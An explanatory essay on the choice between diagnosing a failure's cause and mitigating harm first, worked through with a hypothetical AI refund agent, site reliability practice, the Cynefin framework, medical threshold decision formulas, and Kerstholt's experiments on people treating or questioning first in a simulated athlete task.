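# Diagnosing or responding first when an AI system fails for unknown reasons

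## The choice between finding the cause and limiting the harm

When a technical system fails and nobody knows why, the people responsible for it can look for the cause or act at once to limit the damage. Both take time and attention, and both are scarce in an emergency. Doctors, pilots and plant operators have long faced this choice. Companies now face it with artificial intelligence too, because they run AI systems whose behaviour the builders cannot fully explain, and because they have begun to let AI systems repair other software.

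Suppose a shop uses an AI support agent, built on a language model, to read customers' messages, look up the returns policy and pay refunds. At 2 p.m., three changes go live: a new version of the language model, a rewritten returns policy and an update to the payment software. At 3 p.m., someone in accounts notices that the agent is refunding orders months past the return deadline and has refunded some customers twice. The wrong payments cost the shop about $100 a minute, and no one knows which of the three changes caused them, or whether any of them did.

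The operator on duty has four options. She can wait, in case this is a *false alarm*, a warning sign that would pass without any intervention (accounts may have misread a batch of goodwill payments). She can investigate, at a cost of $100 a minute. She can roll back, restoring the earlier versions, which takes perhaps ten minutes and achieves nothing if the cause lies elsewhere. Or she can switch the agent off, which stops its good refunds along with its bad ones and leaves customers queuing for human staff. If the payment software is causing the double payments, switching off the agent won't end them, because the staff's refunds will go out twice too.

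### The terms

*Diagnosis* means finding the cause of a failure in enough detail to predict what a given remedy will do. Finding that the new policy text omits the 30-day limit is a diagnosis, because it implies that restoring the old text will work, but noticing that the new model is acting strangely is not. *Mitigation* is any action that stops or reduces the harm, whether or not anyone knows the cause. *Resolution* removes the cause so that the failure does not return. *Triage* is deciding, under time pressure, how to divide effort between diagnosis and mitigation, and in what order. An operator following an *act-first* strategy applies a remedy, watches its effect and tries another if it fails. An operator following a *diagnose-first* strategy gathers information on the cause before applying any remedy.

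A *rollback* returns software, a model or a configuration to an earlier version that people believe is good. It is the most common way to reach a *known-good state*, an earlier or simpler state of the system that people trust to be safe and can return to. Rollbacks, restarts and moving traffic elsewhere are *generic mitigations*, which are prepared actions that help against many different causes.

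Engineers who study dependable computing also separate fault, error and failure. The fault is the original defect, such as a missing line in the policy. The error is the incorrect internal state that results when something activates the fault, such as the agent marking a six-month-old order as eligible. The failure is the incorrect service that follows, in this case the payment. A fault can lie dormant for years. The distinction matters for triage because an operator can still prevent a failure after the error has occurred. A cap on refunds, for example, prevents many failures but leaves the fault in place.

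### Why the cause can be hard to see

The obvious approach is to ask what changed last. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter in Google's handbook on site reliability engineering (the running of large online services), recommends this because a working system tends to keep working until something acts on it. In the shop, any one of the three recent changes could be responsible, or any two together, or all three. That makes seven possible explanations, not counting causes outside the list. Google's engineers warn that several factors can jointly cause a failure that none of them would cause alone. If the fault needs both the new model and the new policy, undoing either will end the wrong refunds, and the operator will blame whichever she undid first.

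A delay between a change and its effect can hide the connection completely. The same chapter describes an application whose response times grew nearly tenfold on a Saturday, days after the latest changes to the application and the systems beneath it had finished.

Size and interconnection make a failure harder to diagnose. *Beyond the limits of knowledge* (Judge, Elahi and colleagues) describes a power cut in England in August 2019 that began with a lightning strike, affected over a million users, and led to failures in railways, hospitals, water supply and airports. Two major power stations shut down, but the many small generators that had joined the network over the previous decade may together have lost more power. Someone looking for a single large fault would have found the power stations and might have missed the small generators.

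Failures are also harder to diagnose in machine learning systems. In ordinary software an engineer can read the instructions that produced a result, whereas a language model's behaviour comes from parameters set by training, which nobody wrote. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. They point out that such a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while their quality falls, with no software error to alert anyone. Faults also spread from one part to the next, so bad data can corrupt the output of a model that is working correctly. When a system writes answers from documents it looks up, a poor answer may mean that a document was missing, that the search returned an irrelevant one, or that the model misused a good one. An operator who checks only the final answer cannot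 tell which. None of the 94 sources covered a whole production system, which suggests that many operators would start looking for the cause with information about only part of their system.

Richard Cook, a physician, argued more generally in his short essay *How Complex Systems Fail* (revised several times up to 2000) that complex systems always contain several flaws at once. Each flaw is too small to cause a failure by itself, so people treat it as minor, and the mix of flaws keeps changing as technology and working habits change. He concluded that complex systems run "as broken systems", kept going by redundancy and human effort. In 2009 the engineering blog Kitchen Soap called the essay required reading for anyone who runs a large website.

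If Cook is right, an investigator who looks for a defect will nearly always find one, whether or not it had anything to do with the failure. Even a known-good state would have flaws that simply haven't caused harm recently. Diagnosis can still be useful, but both points are reasons not to treat the first plausible defect as the cause.

There may be no broken part to find. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on safety engineering that starts from the possibility of a major outage in which no single component fails.

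### "Mitigate first"

People who run online services have a rule for such moments, which is to mitigate first. *Effective Troubleshooting* tells engineers in a major outage to ignore the instinct to look for the root cause and instead make the system work as well as it can under the circumstances. They might divert traffic from a broken cluster of machines, drop traffic to stop a failure from spreading, or disable parts of the service to lighten the load. The chapter compares them to novice pilots, who learn that their first job in an emergency is to fly the aeroplane. It also tells engineers to save evidence, such as logs, for later diagnosis, which people easily forget to do under pressure. In the shop, that means copying the agent's conversations and the current configuration before anyone rolls anything back.

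The rule is practical only if responders can do something useful without a diagnosis. Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, argues for building such actions in advance, because preparing a broadly applicable remedy is far easier than speeding up diagnosis. Her list includes rolling back the program or its data, adding capacity, moving traffic to another region, blocking a single abusive user and running a reduced service. She also insists that teams practice these actions, because far too many believe they have a safe rollback and discover during an outage that they do not.

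Chapman (2026), in *The fix-forward trap*, explains why engineers who accept the rule to mitigate first still break it. In his account, an outage ends for customers once it is mitigated, but the company's work continues until someone has found the cause, tested a repair and released it. Going straight for the repair ("fixing forward") can finish that work sooner if the diagnosis is correct and the repair works the first time. If either condition fails, customers have to wait through every further attempt.

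In Chapman's typical case, the team has a theory fifteen minutes into an outage and starts on a repair. At thirty minutes the repair is almost ready, and a rollback would take ten or fifteen minutes, so carrying on seems sensible. At sixty minutes the repair is still almost ready, and a rollback now feels like throwing away an hour's work. The team reasons the same way at ninety minutes. If the team had begun the rollback when it formed its theory, customers would have had their service back about thirty minutes into the outage. Chapman, who is also a pilot, compares this to plan continuation bias in aviation, in which a crew continues a landing into worsening weather because each sign of trouble is small. He reports that NASA researchers found this pattern in nearly half of the crew-error accidents they studied.

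When he runs an incident, he allows fixing forward only after asking how confident the team is in its diagnosis, how long the repair will realistically take, what happens if it fails, and whether anything prevents mitigating first and repairing afterwards. This seems right, but neither Chapman nor Mace counts the outages handled each way, and the case for the rule rests on working experience and the logic of the two clocks.

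Most of the exceptions to the rule come from its own advocates. Mace concedes that an operator needs enough diagnosis to know what kind of failure they face. If a new release is causing errors in one region, moving traffic away from it stops helping half an hour later, when the next region receives the same release. Chapman notes that a change to a database's structure can make a rollback risky. Some failures, called metastable, sustain themselves after the event that triggered them has gone, so undoing that event does not end them. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) still puts mitigation before root cause, "often before we even know why it broke". But in its demonstration, a simulated outage, the generic remedy of a restart fails. The engineer then has to diagnose the problem, and an AI tool finds a faulty configuration change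 in under two minutes.

That speed could change the rule to mitigate first. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, makes two points against automatic rollback. First, when AI tools write code so fast that dozens of changes go live in quick succession, returning to the last good version may also remove security patches added since then. Second, diagnosis is getting faster. The paper reports that automated investigation dashboards cut the average time to mitigation by roughly 44 percent for the incidents they cover. Google's AI agent for responding to alerts looks for a root cause before it chooses a mitigation. These are a company's reports about its own tools. Even so, "mitigate first" is advice for when diagnosis is slow and rolling back is safe, and neither condition is permanent. How long to look before acting depends on the rate of harm, the chance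 that looking will change the decision and the harm a wrong remedy would do, all of which can be put into a formula.

### Fail-safe and safe-fail

Designers can make part of this choice in advance. A *fail-safe* system moves to a safe state when a part of it fails. On a train with automatic air brakes, pressure in a pipe along the carriages keeps the brakes off. If the pipe bursts or the train comes apart, the pressure drops and the brakes go on without anyone having to find the cause first. The design depends on knowing beforehand which state is safe. A train is usually safe standing still, but an aircraft in flight can't stop where it is.

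A *safe-fail* design assumes that failures will happen and aims to keep each one small, noticeable and recoverable. Releasing a change to a few users first limits the harm and also helps find the cause. Suppose the shop had given the new model to one customer in a hundred for the first day. If the model was at fault, the wrong refunds would have cost about $1 a minute instead of $100, and comparing those customers with the rest would have pointed to the model as the cause.

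The Cynefin Company, a consultancy founded by the management theorist Dave Snowden, treats the move from fail-safe design to safe-fail experiments as central to managing complex systems. It argues that people cannot design for a chosen outcome when nobody can know in advance what will happen, so they can run several small experiments in parallel, strengthen those that help and damp down those that do harm. The company's *Safe-fail probes* (2007) says the main requirement is that people can observe the result of each experiment, since otherwise they will not know which to strengthen.

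### Cynefin, and how to know where one is

The experiments belong to a wider scheme. Kurtz and Snowden, in *The new dynamics of strategy*, set out the Cynefin framework (a Welsh word, roughly "habitat") in 2003 as an aid to decisions in organisations. It sorts situations by how cause relates to effect:

- Where the relation is known, people should recognise the type of case and apply standard practice.
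- Where it is knowable with time and expertise, they should analyse and then respond.
- Where it is complex, and causes make sense only in retrospect, they should probe, watch for patterns and then respond.
- In chaos, where no relation is visible and there is no time to look for one, they should act quickly to reduce the turbulence and then see what their action did.

A fifth domain, disorder, covers cases in which people disagree about which of the other four they are in.

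Under this scheme, neither "diagnose first" nor "mitigate first" is right in every situation. Kurtz and Snowden also see the two as overlapping, since in complex and chaotic situations "every intervention is also a diagnostic". In the shop example, if the operator undoes all three changes and the wrong refunds stop, she learns that the cause is probably among them. Undoing them one at a time would tell her more, but more wrong refunds would go out in the meantime.

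The framework gives no test for telling which situation one is in, and Kurtz and Snowden do not claim that it does. During an incident, a refund agent with one bad line in its policy looks the same as one with several interacting faults. People mostly learn whether a cause can be found by finding it, or by searching for a long time without success. Kurtz and Snowden say the framework's value lies less in logical argument or empirical verification than in its effect on the people who use it. They also observe that people who disagree about a problem pull it towards the domain that suits their own skills, so experts want more research and would-be dictators want a crisis.

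*Safe-fail probes* comes closer to an answer. It suggests breaking a problem into parts that each clearly belong to one domain, and treating difficulty in doing so as a sign of complexity. It also advises people to treat a problem as complex, and experiment, if an answer exists but would take too long to find. The second rule is more useful in an incident because people have to judge how long the answer would take to find rather than what kind of system they are dealing with. The first rule requires a workshop, ideally lasting about half a day, and the shop would have lost about $24,000 by the fourth hour.

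Lane, Clay-Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Creating a healthcare variant CYNEFIN framework to improve leadership and urgent decision-making*, propose that leaders in a crisis assume chaos by default and act first, then probe, make sense of the findings and respond. The researchers most fear that a leader will mistake a complex or chaotic problem for a simple one. When a patient's blood pressure is falling, a doctor can order intravenous fluid before anyone knows why, while colleagues look for the cause. The researchers illustrate the method with this kind of emergency and with a measles exposure in a hospital, and they acknowledge that it still needs testing. They add that the first action should be the least invasive one that makes the situation safe. In the shop, that action is probably not among the operator's original four moves. She could hold every refund for human approval, let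 the agent keep answering questions, and start reading the logs.

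## Calculating when to act, when to investigate and when to wait

A doctor who suspects a disease but can't confirm it has much the same options as the operator in the shop. She can treat, order a test or wait. Two physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, worked out the choice between treating and waiting in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975, and their paper *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added the test. It sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test only between the two.

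### Acting or waiting

Let p be the probability that a remedy fits the cause, B the benefit if it does and R the harm if it does not. In the shop, the remedy is a rollback, and a false alarm counts as a case where it does not fit.

We can measure losses in minutes of wrong refunds, at $100 a minute. Suppose that without a rollback the losses would continue for another 100 minutes before staff ended them some other way, so B is 100. A needless rollback would use up some staff time and lose whatever was good in the new versions. Suppose that this is equivalent to 20 minutes of wrong refunds, so R is 20.

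Waiting is the baseline and counts as zero. The expected value of rolling back (the average result over many such incidents) is pB − (1 − p)R, and the operator should roll back if that is above zero:

pB > (1 − p)R

p(B + R) > R

p > R/(B + R)

Here the threshold is 20/120, or one in six. An operator who thinks the rollback has a one-in-four chance of working should go ahead, even though she expects it to fail. The threshold depends on the ratio of B to R, so it can be very low or very high. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with cancer. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but chemotherapy is so toxic that they want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start.

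### Paying for an investigation

Suppose the operator can run a check before she decides. She replays the afternoon's refund requests through the old versions and sees whether they refuse the wrong ones. If the rollback would work, the check comes out positive with probability s, its sensitivity. If the rollback would not work, the check still comes out positive with probability f, its false-positive rate. The check costs T whatever the result. If she rolls back only on a positive result, the expected value is

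psB − (1 − p)fR − T

Checking is better than waiting when this is above zero:

p(sB + fR) > fR + T

p > (fR + T)/(fR + sB)

Rolling back at once is better than checking when

pB − (1 − p)R > psB − (1 − p)fR − T

p(1 − s)B + T > (1 − p)(1 − f)R

p > ((1 − f)R − T)/((1 − f)R + (1 − s)B)

Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, reaches the same two formulas by counting the costs of mistakes instead of the benefits of success. With B at 100, s at 0.9 and f at 0.1, they give these limits:

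| Harm of a wrong rollback (R) | Cost of the check (T) | Wait if p is below | Investigate if p is between | Roll back at once if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0.065 | 0.065 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.13 and 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 20 | more than about 13.3 | 0.17 | never | 0.17 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.27 and 0.89 | 0.89 |

When checking causes little loss, an operator who gives the rollback a one-in-three chance of working and one who gives it a one-in-ten chance should both check first. When the loss from checking rises to 10, neither should check; the more confident operator should roll back and the other should wait. Above about 13.3, nobody should check. That limit is the check's maximum value, (s − f)BR/(B + R), which applies only to an operator who gives the rollback exactly a one-in-six chance and so has no preference between acting and waiting.

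The bottom row of the table describes an irreversible remedy, such as restoring a database from last night's backup and losing today's orders. If the operator can't investigate first, she should be at least two-thirds sure before acting. If she can, she should investigate at most confidence levels, including 80 percent.

The *value of information* is the expected result with a free check minus the best expected result without one. At a probability of 0.3, with R at 20, the expected result is 16 for rolling back at once and 25.6 for using the check, so the operator should accept a loss of up to 9.6 to run it. At 0.5 she should accept no more than 4. Above 0.64 even a free check has no value, because she would roll back even after a negative result, when the rollback would still have a better than one-in-six chance of working. A volume from the National Academies Press gives the example of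 an exercise test that leaves the probability of disease at 0.98 if the result is abnormal and 0.76 if it is normal. A doctor who would treat at 0.76 would treat after either result, so the test wouldn't help her decide. An operator can apply this without arithmetic by naming the result that would change her mind before she looks for it.

Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, applies the model to a patient who may have a blood clot in a deep vein. He estimates that anti-clotting drugs lower the risk of death by 8 percentage points if there is a clot and raise it by 1 point if there isn't, so treating is better than not treating when the probability of a clot is above one in nine. An X-ray of the veins would show whether there is a clot, but he assumes it has a 0.2 percent risk of killing the patient. The X-ray is worth that risk when the probability of a clot is between 2.5 and 80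 percent.

In Burkina Faso, the model's results contradicted World Health Organization guidance, which was to test feverish patients for malaria and treat those who tested positive. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* (Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues, 2013) used data from earlier studies of 5,220 patients. In the rainy season, malaria caused 63 percent of fevers in children under five. A test for these children was worth at most €0.44 but cost €0.71, so the researchers recommended treating them without testing. For adults in the same season, nurses should test if only deaths counted, but should neither test nor give the standard drugs if costs counted too. Both calculations used the same medical facts, so people can agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether to investigate.

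### Trying several remedies in order

There are often several possible remedies. Suppose that exactly one of the shop's three changes caused the wrong refunds and that the operator can undo only one change at a time. The times below include the time spent watching to see whether the wrong refunds stop.

| Remedy | Probability that it works | Minutes | Probability per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the old policy | 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 |
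| Restore the old model | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Restore the old payment software | 0.3 | 15 | 0.02 |

She should try them in order of probability divided by time, highest first. She spends 2 minutes on the policy, then 10 minutes on the model in the 80 percent of cases where the policy wasn't the cause, then 15 minutes on the payment software in the 30 percent where neither was. The average is 2 + 8 + 4.5, or 14.5 minutes. Trying the most likely cause first, then the next most likely, would take 17.9 minutes on average and cost the shop $340 more.

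The proof compares two neighbouring remedies, a and b. Trying a before b adds a's time in the cases where b would have worked, and saves b's time in the cases where a works. So a should go first if its probability of working times b's time is larger than b's probability times a's time, which is the same as a having the higher ratio of probability to time. Swapping any neighbouring pair that breaks this order shortens the expected total time.

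In *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, Kalagnanam and Henrion (2013) applied the same rule to inspecting motorcycle engines. They asked experienced mechanics in what order they would check the parts, how likely each part was to be at fault and how long each check took. For poor idling, one mechanic's order would have taken 50 minutes on average, and the order calculated from his estimates would have taken 32. Across five symptoms and two mechanics, the average saving was 14 percent. These times were calculated, not measured on real repairs, and the researchers concede that the mechanics may have had aims other than speed, such as a larger bill. One mechanic accepted the new order, but the other rejected it because he preferred to follow the causal path through the engine. People in laboratory experiments also depart from the optimum.

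The rule rests on strict assumptions, which Ottosen and Jensen (2012) set out in *The Cost of Troubleshooting Cost Clusters with Inside Information*. Only one fault is present, each remedy addresses a different possible fault, and checking whether a remedy worked takes almost no time or money. They also assume "carefulness", meaning that a failed attempt never introduces a new fault.

Carefulness is the assumption that matters most in an emergency. If a failed attempt only does a fixed amount of damage, the operator can convert that damage to minutes and add it to the attempt's time. Suppose that wrongly restoring the old policy would cost $2,000 in refused refunds, the equivalent of 20 minutes. The ratio for restoring the policy falls from 0.10 to 0.2/22, or about 0.009, which moves it from first place to last. But if a failed attempt creates a new fault, her estimates no longer describe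 the system, and the rule doesn't apply.

The assumption that each remedy addresses a different fault is also often wrong, since a restart and a rollback may fix some of the same problems. Lín (2013) shows in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* that if the operator then recalculates the probabilities after each failed remedy and tries the best remaining one, the expected cost is never more than four times the minimum. He also proves that no fast method can guarantee a lower multiple unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. However, he notes that simple methods come close to the best order in practice.

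### Unknown numbers and reversible actions

An operator facing an opaque AI system has little basis for putting p at 0.3 rather than 0.1, and may know no more about R. The model's structure is also open to doubt. In *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi list the assumptions of the 1975 version, including that the patient has at most one illness and that a well-defined, effective treatment exists for it. The one-illness assumption is hard to reconcile with Cook's view that complex systems always contain several flaws at once.

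Rough numbers can settle some cases. Habbema points out that if a doctor knows only that the ratio of benefit to harm is between 5 and 15, the threshold must lie between one in sixteen and one in six, so the choice is clear for any probability outside that range. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, rearrange the formula for doctors who can't put figures on the consequences at all. At a given p, acting is right only if wrongly failing to act is at least (1 − p)/p times as bad as wrongly acting. An operator who puts p at 0.1 needs to decide only whether a missed rollback would be at least nine times as bad as a needless one.

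Both methods still need an estimate of p, and experts may not agree on one. In the motorcycle study, the calculated order kept its advantage until the estimates were wrong by a factor of about 2.5. But the mechanics disagreed about which parts failed most often, probably because they had worked on different motorcycles. A newly released language model has no repair history on which to base an estimate.

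People can often control R even when they can't estimate it. If the operator can undo a needless rollback in two minutes, R is about 2. The threshold for acting then drops to 2 percent, and the check from the earlier example is worth at most 1.6, so she hardly needs to know p. The "mitigate first" rule is a special case of the formula that holds only while R is small.

The same arithmetic gives the value of reversibility. Suppose p is 0.3 and the check costs 10. If the rollback is irreversible and R is 200, the operator does best to run the check, with an expected gain of 3. If the rollback can be undone and R is 2, she does best to roll back at once, with an expected gain of 28.6. Being able to undo the rollback is therefore worth about 26 minutes of wrong refunds, or $2,600, in each incident of this kind. The shop can compare that with the cost of keeping the copies that make it possible.

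### Acting in order to learn

A failed remedy helps narrow down the cause, but the threshold model leaves this out because it treats acting as the final step. In *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, Breese and Heckerman (2013) account for it by updating the probability of every fault after each repair. They also calculate the cost of a reversible experiment. If a computer fails to print over a network, for example, a technician can switch it to a local printer, see what happens and switch it back. The cost of this plan is the cost of switching both ways and observing the result, plus the expected cost of the repairs that follow each possible result.

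In the shop, the operator could return a tenth of customers to the old model for ten minutes and compare their refunds with everyone else's. This counts as a check with a low T in the formulas, even though it also changes the live system and spares some customers the fault.

Working out the best complete plan of experiments and repairs is usually too hard. *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies* (2011) describes a shortcut that looks one step ahead. The troubleshooter compares the best plan of repairs alone with the best plan of one observation followed by repairs. If the observation lowers the expected cost, she makes it and compares again. The shortcut can miss two observations that are useful only together, but an operator can do a rough version in her head.

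### Delay and lost evidence

So far T has been a fixed amount, but delaying a rollback costs the shop money only if the rollback would have worked. Otherwise, the wrong refunds would have gone out anyway. Subtracting the cost of the delay, D, from the benefit of acting after a check makes the expected value of checking ps(B − D) − (1 − p)fR − T.

With R at 20 and T at 4, a check that takes half an hour narrows the investigation zone from 0.065–0.50 to 0.09–0.25. The lower limit rises only slightly, but the upper limit halves, so the operator needs only half as much confidence to act at once. A slow investigation is therefore most wasteful for an operator who already has a good idea of what is wrong.

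Guidelines for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, follow this pattern. De Pascale, Cutuli and colleagues review the 2026 version in *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* (2026). Patients in septic shock should get antibiotics immediately, because their risk of death rises with each hour of delay. If sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, doctors should do a quick, focused investigation, which may take up to three hours.

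Antibiotics also show that acting can destroy evidence. Doctors grow bacteria from a patient's blood to find out which drug will work, but the first dose can kill the bacteria they need for the test. In one study that De Pascale and colleagues cite, 31.4 percent of blood cultures were positive before antibiotics and 19.4 percent afterwards. *Use of Antimicrobials for Bloodstream Infections in the Intensive Care Unit* reports a sharper fall, from 57.1 to 25.7 percent, among 35 patients who had blood samples taken both before and after treatment.

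An operator can count lost evidence as a cost, L, that she pays whether or not the remedy works. This raises the threshold for acting to (R + L)/(B + R). If a restart would wipe records worth $1,000, the equivalent of 10 minutes of wrong refunds, the threshold rises from one in six to one in four. Saving the evidence before acting is usually cheaper, since taking two minutes to copy the records costs at most $200 in further wrong refunds. Doctors similarly take blood before giving the first dose of antibiotics, but in septic shock they must not let the sampling delay treatment.

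## Experiments on people who could treat first or ask first

The formulas describe what an operator should do once she has assigned numbers to her options. Psychologists have studied what people do in simulated emergencies, where the researchers can calculate the best strategy and count how often people follow it.

Kleinmuntz and Thomas (1987), in *The value of action and inference in dynamic decision making*, asked people to cure simulated patients of an unknown disease. Participants could diagnose or treat first.

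Kleinmuntz and Thomas varied two features of the task, the risk of the treatments and a decision aid that made patients' responses to treatment easier to interpret. The aid should have helped participants who treated first. Riskier treatments strengthened the case for diagnosing first because they left less opportunity to correct a mistake. Both features affected how well participants did, but most participants did not treat first even when that would have produced better results. Bakken (1989), in *Learning in Dynamic Simulation Games; Using Performance as a Measure*, attributed this to too much reliance on inference.

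The result resembles Chapman's account of engineers who fix forward, although these participants had no rule to break.

### The athlete task

José Kerstholt, a researcher at the Dutch institute TNO, built a simpler task and used it in a series of experiments in the 1990s. *Learning effects on strategy selection in a dynamic task environment* (Kerstholt, 1994) describes one version.

The participant looks after an athlete who is running a race. A graph shows the athlete's fitness, which starts at 100 and occasionally begins to fall. If it reaches 0, the athlete collapses. The fall from 100 to 0 takes 25 seconds under low time pressure and 8.3 seconds under high time pressure.

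Half of the falls are false alarms, in which fitness recovers by itself once it reaches 50. A metabolism problem causes 30 percent of falls, and temperature and circulation problems cause 10 percent each. Each disorder has one cure: a drink for metabolism, cooling for temperature and rest for circulation. The line on the graph turns upwards after the right treatment and keeps falling after a wrong one.

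Before treating, the participant can ask about up to four symptoms and get a yes or no to each. No answer is conclusive, as the chances of a "yes" show:

| Symptom | Temperature problem | Circulation problem | Metabolism problem | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red colour | 90% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Feeling sick | 20% | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Tired | 30% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Thirsty | 30% | 20% | 70% | 30% |

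Participants start with 100 guilders. They pay 0.50 for each question, 1 for each treatment and 5 for each collapse, and they earn 2.50 for each correct treatment.

Kerstholt first simulated two strategies. The diagnose-first strategy was to ask all four questions, calculate the most probable cause, treat it, and move to the next most probable cause if that failed. The act-first strategy was to ask nothing and always try a drink, then cooling, then rest. She ran both 5,000 times in each of six conditions, combining three speeds of decline with two starting points, a fitness of 75 or 50. Acting first earned more at every speed, even though she assumed a treatment took five seconds and a question only one. Waiting until fitness had dropped to 50 also earned more than starting at 75.

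The prices explain much of this. Four questions and one treatment cost 3 guilders and a cure earned 2.50, so the simulated diagnose-first strategy lost money even when its first treatment worked. But nobody had to ask all four questions, and the table allows a fairer comparison. Once fitness fell below 50, a false alarm was no longer possible, which left a 60 percent chance of a metabolism problem and a 20 percent chance of each of the other two disorders.

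Kerstholt treats "feeling sick" as the best first question because it reduces uncertainty the most across all four causes. But below 50, the probability of a metabolism problem stays at exactly 60 percent whether the answer is yes or no, so the participant should offer a drink first either way. The question is mainly useful for telling real disorders from false alarms, which she can do for free by waiting and watching the graph. Asking about red colour is more useful. If there is time for all three treatments, it cuts the average number of treatments needed from 1.6 to about 1.4, but this saves only 0.22 guilders, less than half the price of the question.

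If there is time for only two treatments, it is worth paying to ask about red colour first. Acting without asking leaves a 20 percent chance that the athlete needs the third treatment and collapses before getting it. If asking still leaves time for two treatments, it lowers that chance to 4 percent and saves 0.80 guilders in collapse penalties alone. The better plan here is to ask one well-chosen question and then act, a mixture that Kerstholt did not simulate.

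### What the students did

Forty students at the University of Utrecht took part, and each dealt with 30 falls in fitness. They all first learned to match combinations of symptoms to causes, which took an average of 205 practice cases. Half then practised the full task for 15 minutes without seeing how much money they had. The other half practised for 30 minutes with a running total on the screen. Kerstholt predicted that the second group would discover that acting first paid better.

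The longer-trained students acted first in 53 percent of cases and the others in 47 percent, a difference well within chance. Students acted first in 50 percent of cases at both speeds of decline. Seven of the 20 students in each training group never asked a question. Nine of the longer-trained students and seven of the others always began with a question, and the rest mixed the two strategies.

Training did help in other ways. The better-trained students finished with 97 guilders on average and the others with 84. They chose treatments faster and more often picked the question that Kerstholt rated best. Practice improved their diagnosis but did not lead them to question whether to diagnose at all. Kerstholt suggests that people infer first and act afterwards when a task looks like a diagnosis problem, and that they then adapt only within that approach, for example by working faster.

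An earlier experiment with 30 students, which Kerstholt (1994), in *Decision making in a dynamic situation*, describes, varied the share of false alarms as well as the speed. These figures cover only the falls with a real disorder behind them:

| Condition | Falls after which the student first asked a question | Falls that ended in collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3 seconds to collapse | 72% | 29% |
| 12.5 seconds | 74% | 19% |
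| 25 seconds | 79% | 10% |
| 75% false alarms | 58% | 31% |
| 50% false alarms | 89% | 17% |
| 25% false alarms | 79% | 10% |

The differences in how often students asked first are not statistically significant, but the differences in collapses are. Waiting explains the collapses better than asking does. The group that asked most often had far fewer collapses than the group that asked least, and students who expected more false alarms waited longer before doing anything. Students also let fitness drop to about the same level before acting, however fast it was falling, which left them much less time when it fell quickly.

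Some of that waiting was sensible, since it avoided paying for questions about false alarms. Kerstholt also found that students diagnosed less accurately when false alarms were common, and she wondered whether they were bored. She measured the gap between the probability of the best diagnosis, given the answers a student had received, and the probability of the one the student chose. Her table labels this gap "accuracy", although a higher number is worse. The gap was 0.53 when 75 percent of alarms were false and 0.12 when 25 percent were.

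The measure may be unfair to the students because it uses only their answers, not the graph. With 75 percent false alarms, the answers will often point to a false alarm. For half of the students, the line always stopped at 50 in a false alarm, so those who saw it go lower could be certain that the disorder was real. Treating the athlete was then correct but would have counted as a poor diagnosis.

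*Decision-making in a dynamic situation* (Kerstholt, 1995) modelled a version of the task that also varied false alarms and time pressure. Most participants again asked first, although simply applying treatments would have earned more and taken less effort.

### How far the results carry over

Kerstholt herself raised the objection that diagnosing first may be quite rational if treatments are expensive compared with questions. She tested this in *The effect of information costs on strategy selection in dynamic tasks* (Kerstholt, 1996), where she chose the payoffs so that acting first earned the most in every condition. Participants acted first when questions were expensive, but when questions were cheap they asked first and did worse than they could have. So people respond to the price of information, but they tend to buy information they don't need when the price is low. Kerstholt attributes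 this to people finding it hard to weigh the price of an answer against its usefulness, and forgetting that asking takes time.

The training is a more serious problem, because students who have just matched symptoms to causes a couple of hundred times may reasonably assume that the researcher wants a diagnosis. For the experiment with 40 students, Kerstholt changed the training so that students also learned whether the athlete really had the disorder that the symptoms suggested, and could see that even the best diagnosis was sometimes wrong. Students asked first in about 75 percent of falls in her previous experiments and about 50 percent in this one. She had also given them more practice, so the new feedback may not explain the whole drop. Still, part of the preference for diagnosis probably comes from being taught to diagnose, and the same could be true of engineers, who spend years learning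 to find causes.

In both 1994 experiments the students also knew the exact probability of each disorder, which an operator with a failing AI system does not. *Decision making in a dynamic task environment* (Kerstholt, 1992) comes closer to the operator's position. Kerstholt ran two experiments with 20 students each and did not tell them that two-thirds of the falls would pass by themselves. When fitness fell slowly, students dealt correctly with 95 percent of the real disorders in the first experiment and 97 percent in the second. When it fell four times as fast, they dealt correctly with 78 and 76 percent. Most of the collapses happened because students started asking too late. At the fastest speed in the second experiment, they lost an average of 1.18 guilders per fall. Kerstholt calculated that asking at fixed levels of 75, 50 and 25 would have lost only 0.17. She did not compare this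 with acting first, so the experiments are evidence that people investigate too late when they don't know how common false alarms are, but not that they should skip the investigation.

Another objection is that a wrong treatment in the athlete task costs only a guilder, takes a few seconds, and never makes the athlete worse. R in the threshold model is therefore tiny, so it is unsurprising that acting first does well. Connolly (1999), in *Action as a fast and frugal heuristic*, argues that acting after little or no thought can give excellent results, but only in environments with certain features. One of these is surely that people can try again after the first attempt.

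Kerstholt and Pieters (1994), in *A comparison of decision making behaviour*, measured how much it helps to be able to wait and to correct mistakes. Twelve students did the athlete task with the graph, so they could wait out false alarms and correct a wrong treatment. Another 24 had no graph and could give only one diagnosis per athlete. The students with the graph earned more overall, but no more than the others when they had only four seconds for each athlete. For the shop's operator, this implies that a reversible rollback is much less attractive if the refunds will do their damage before she can see whether it worked.

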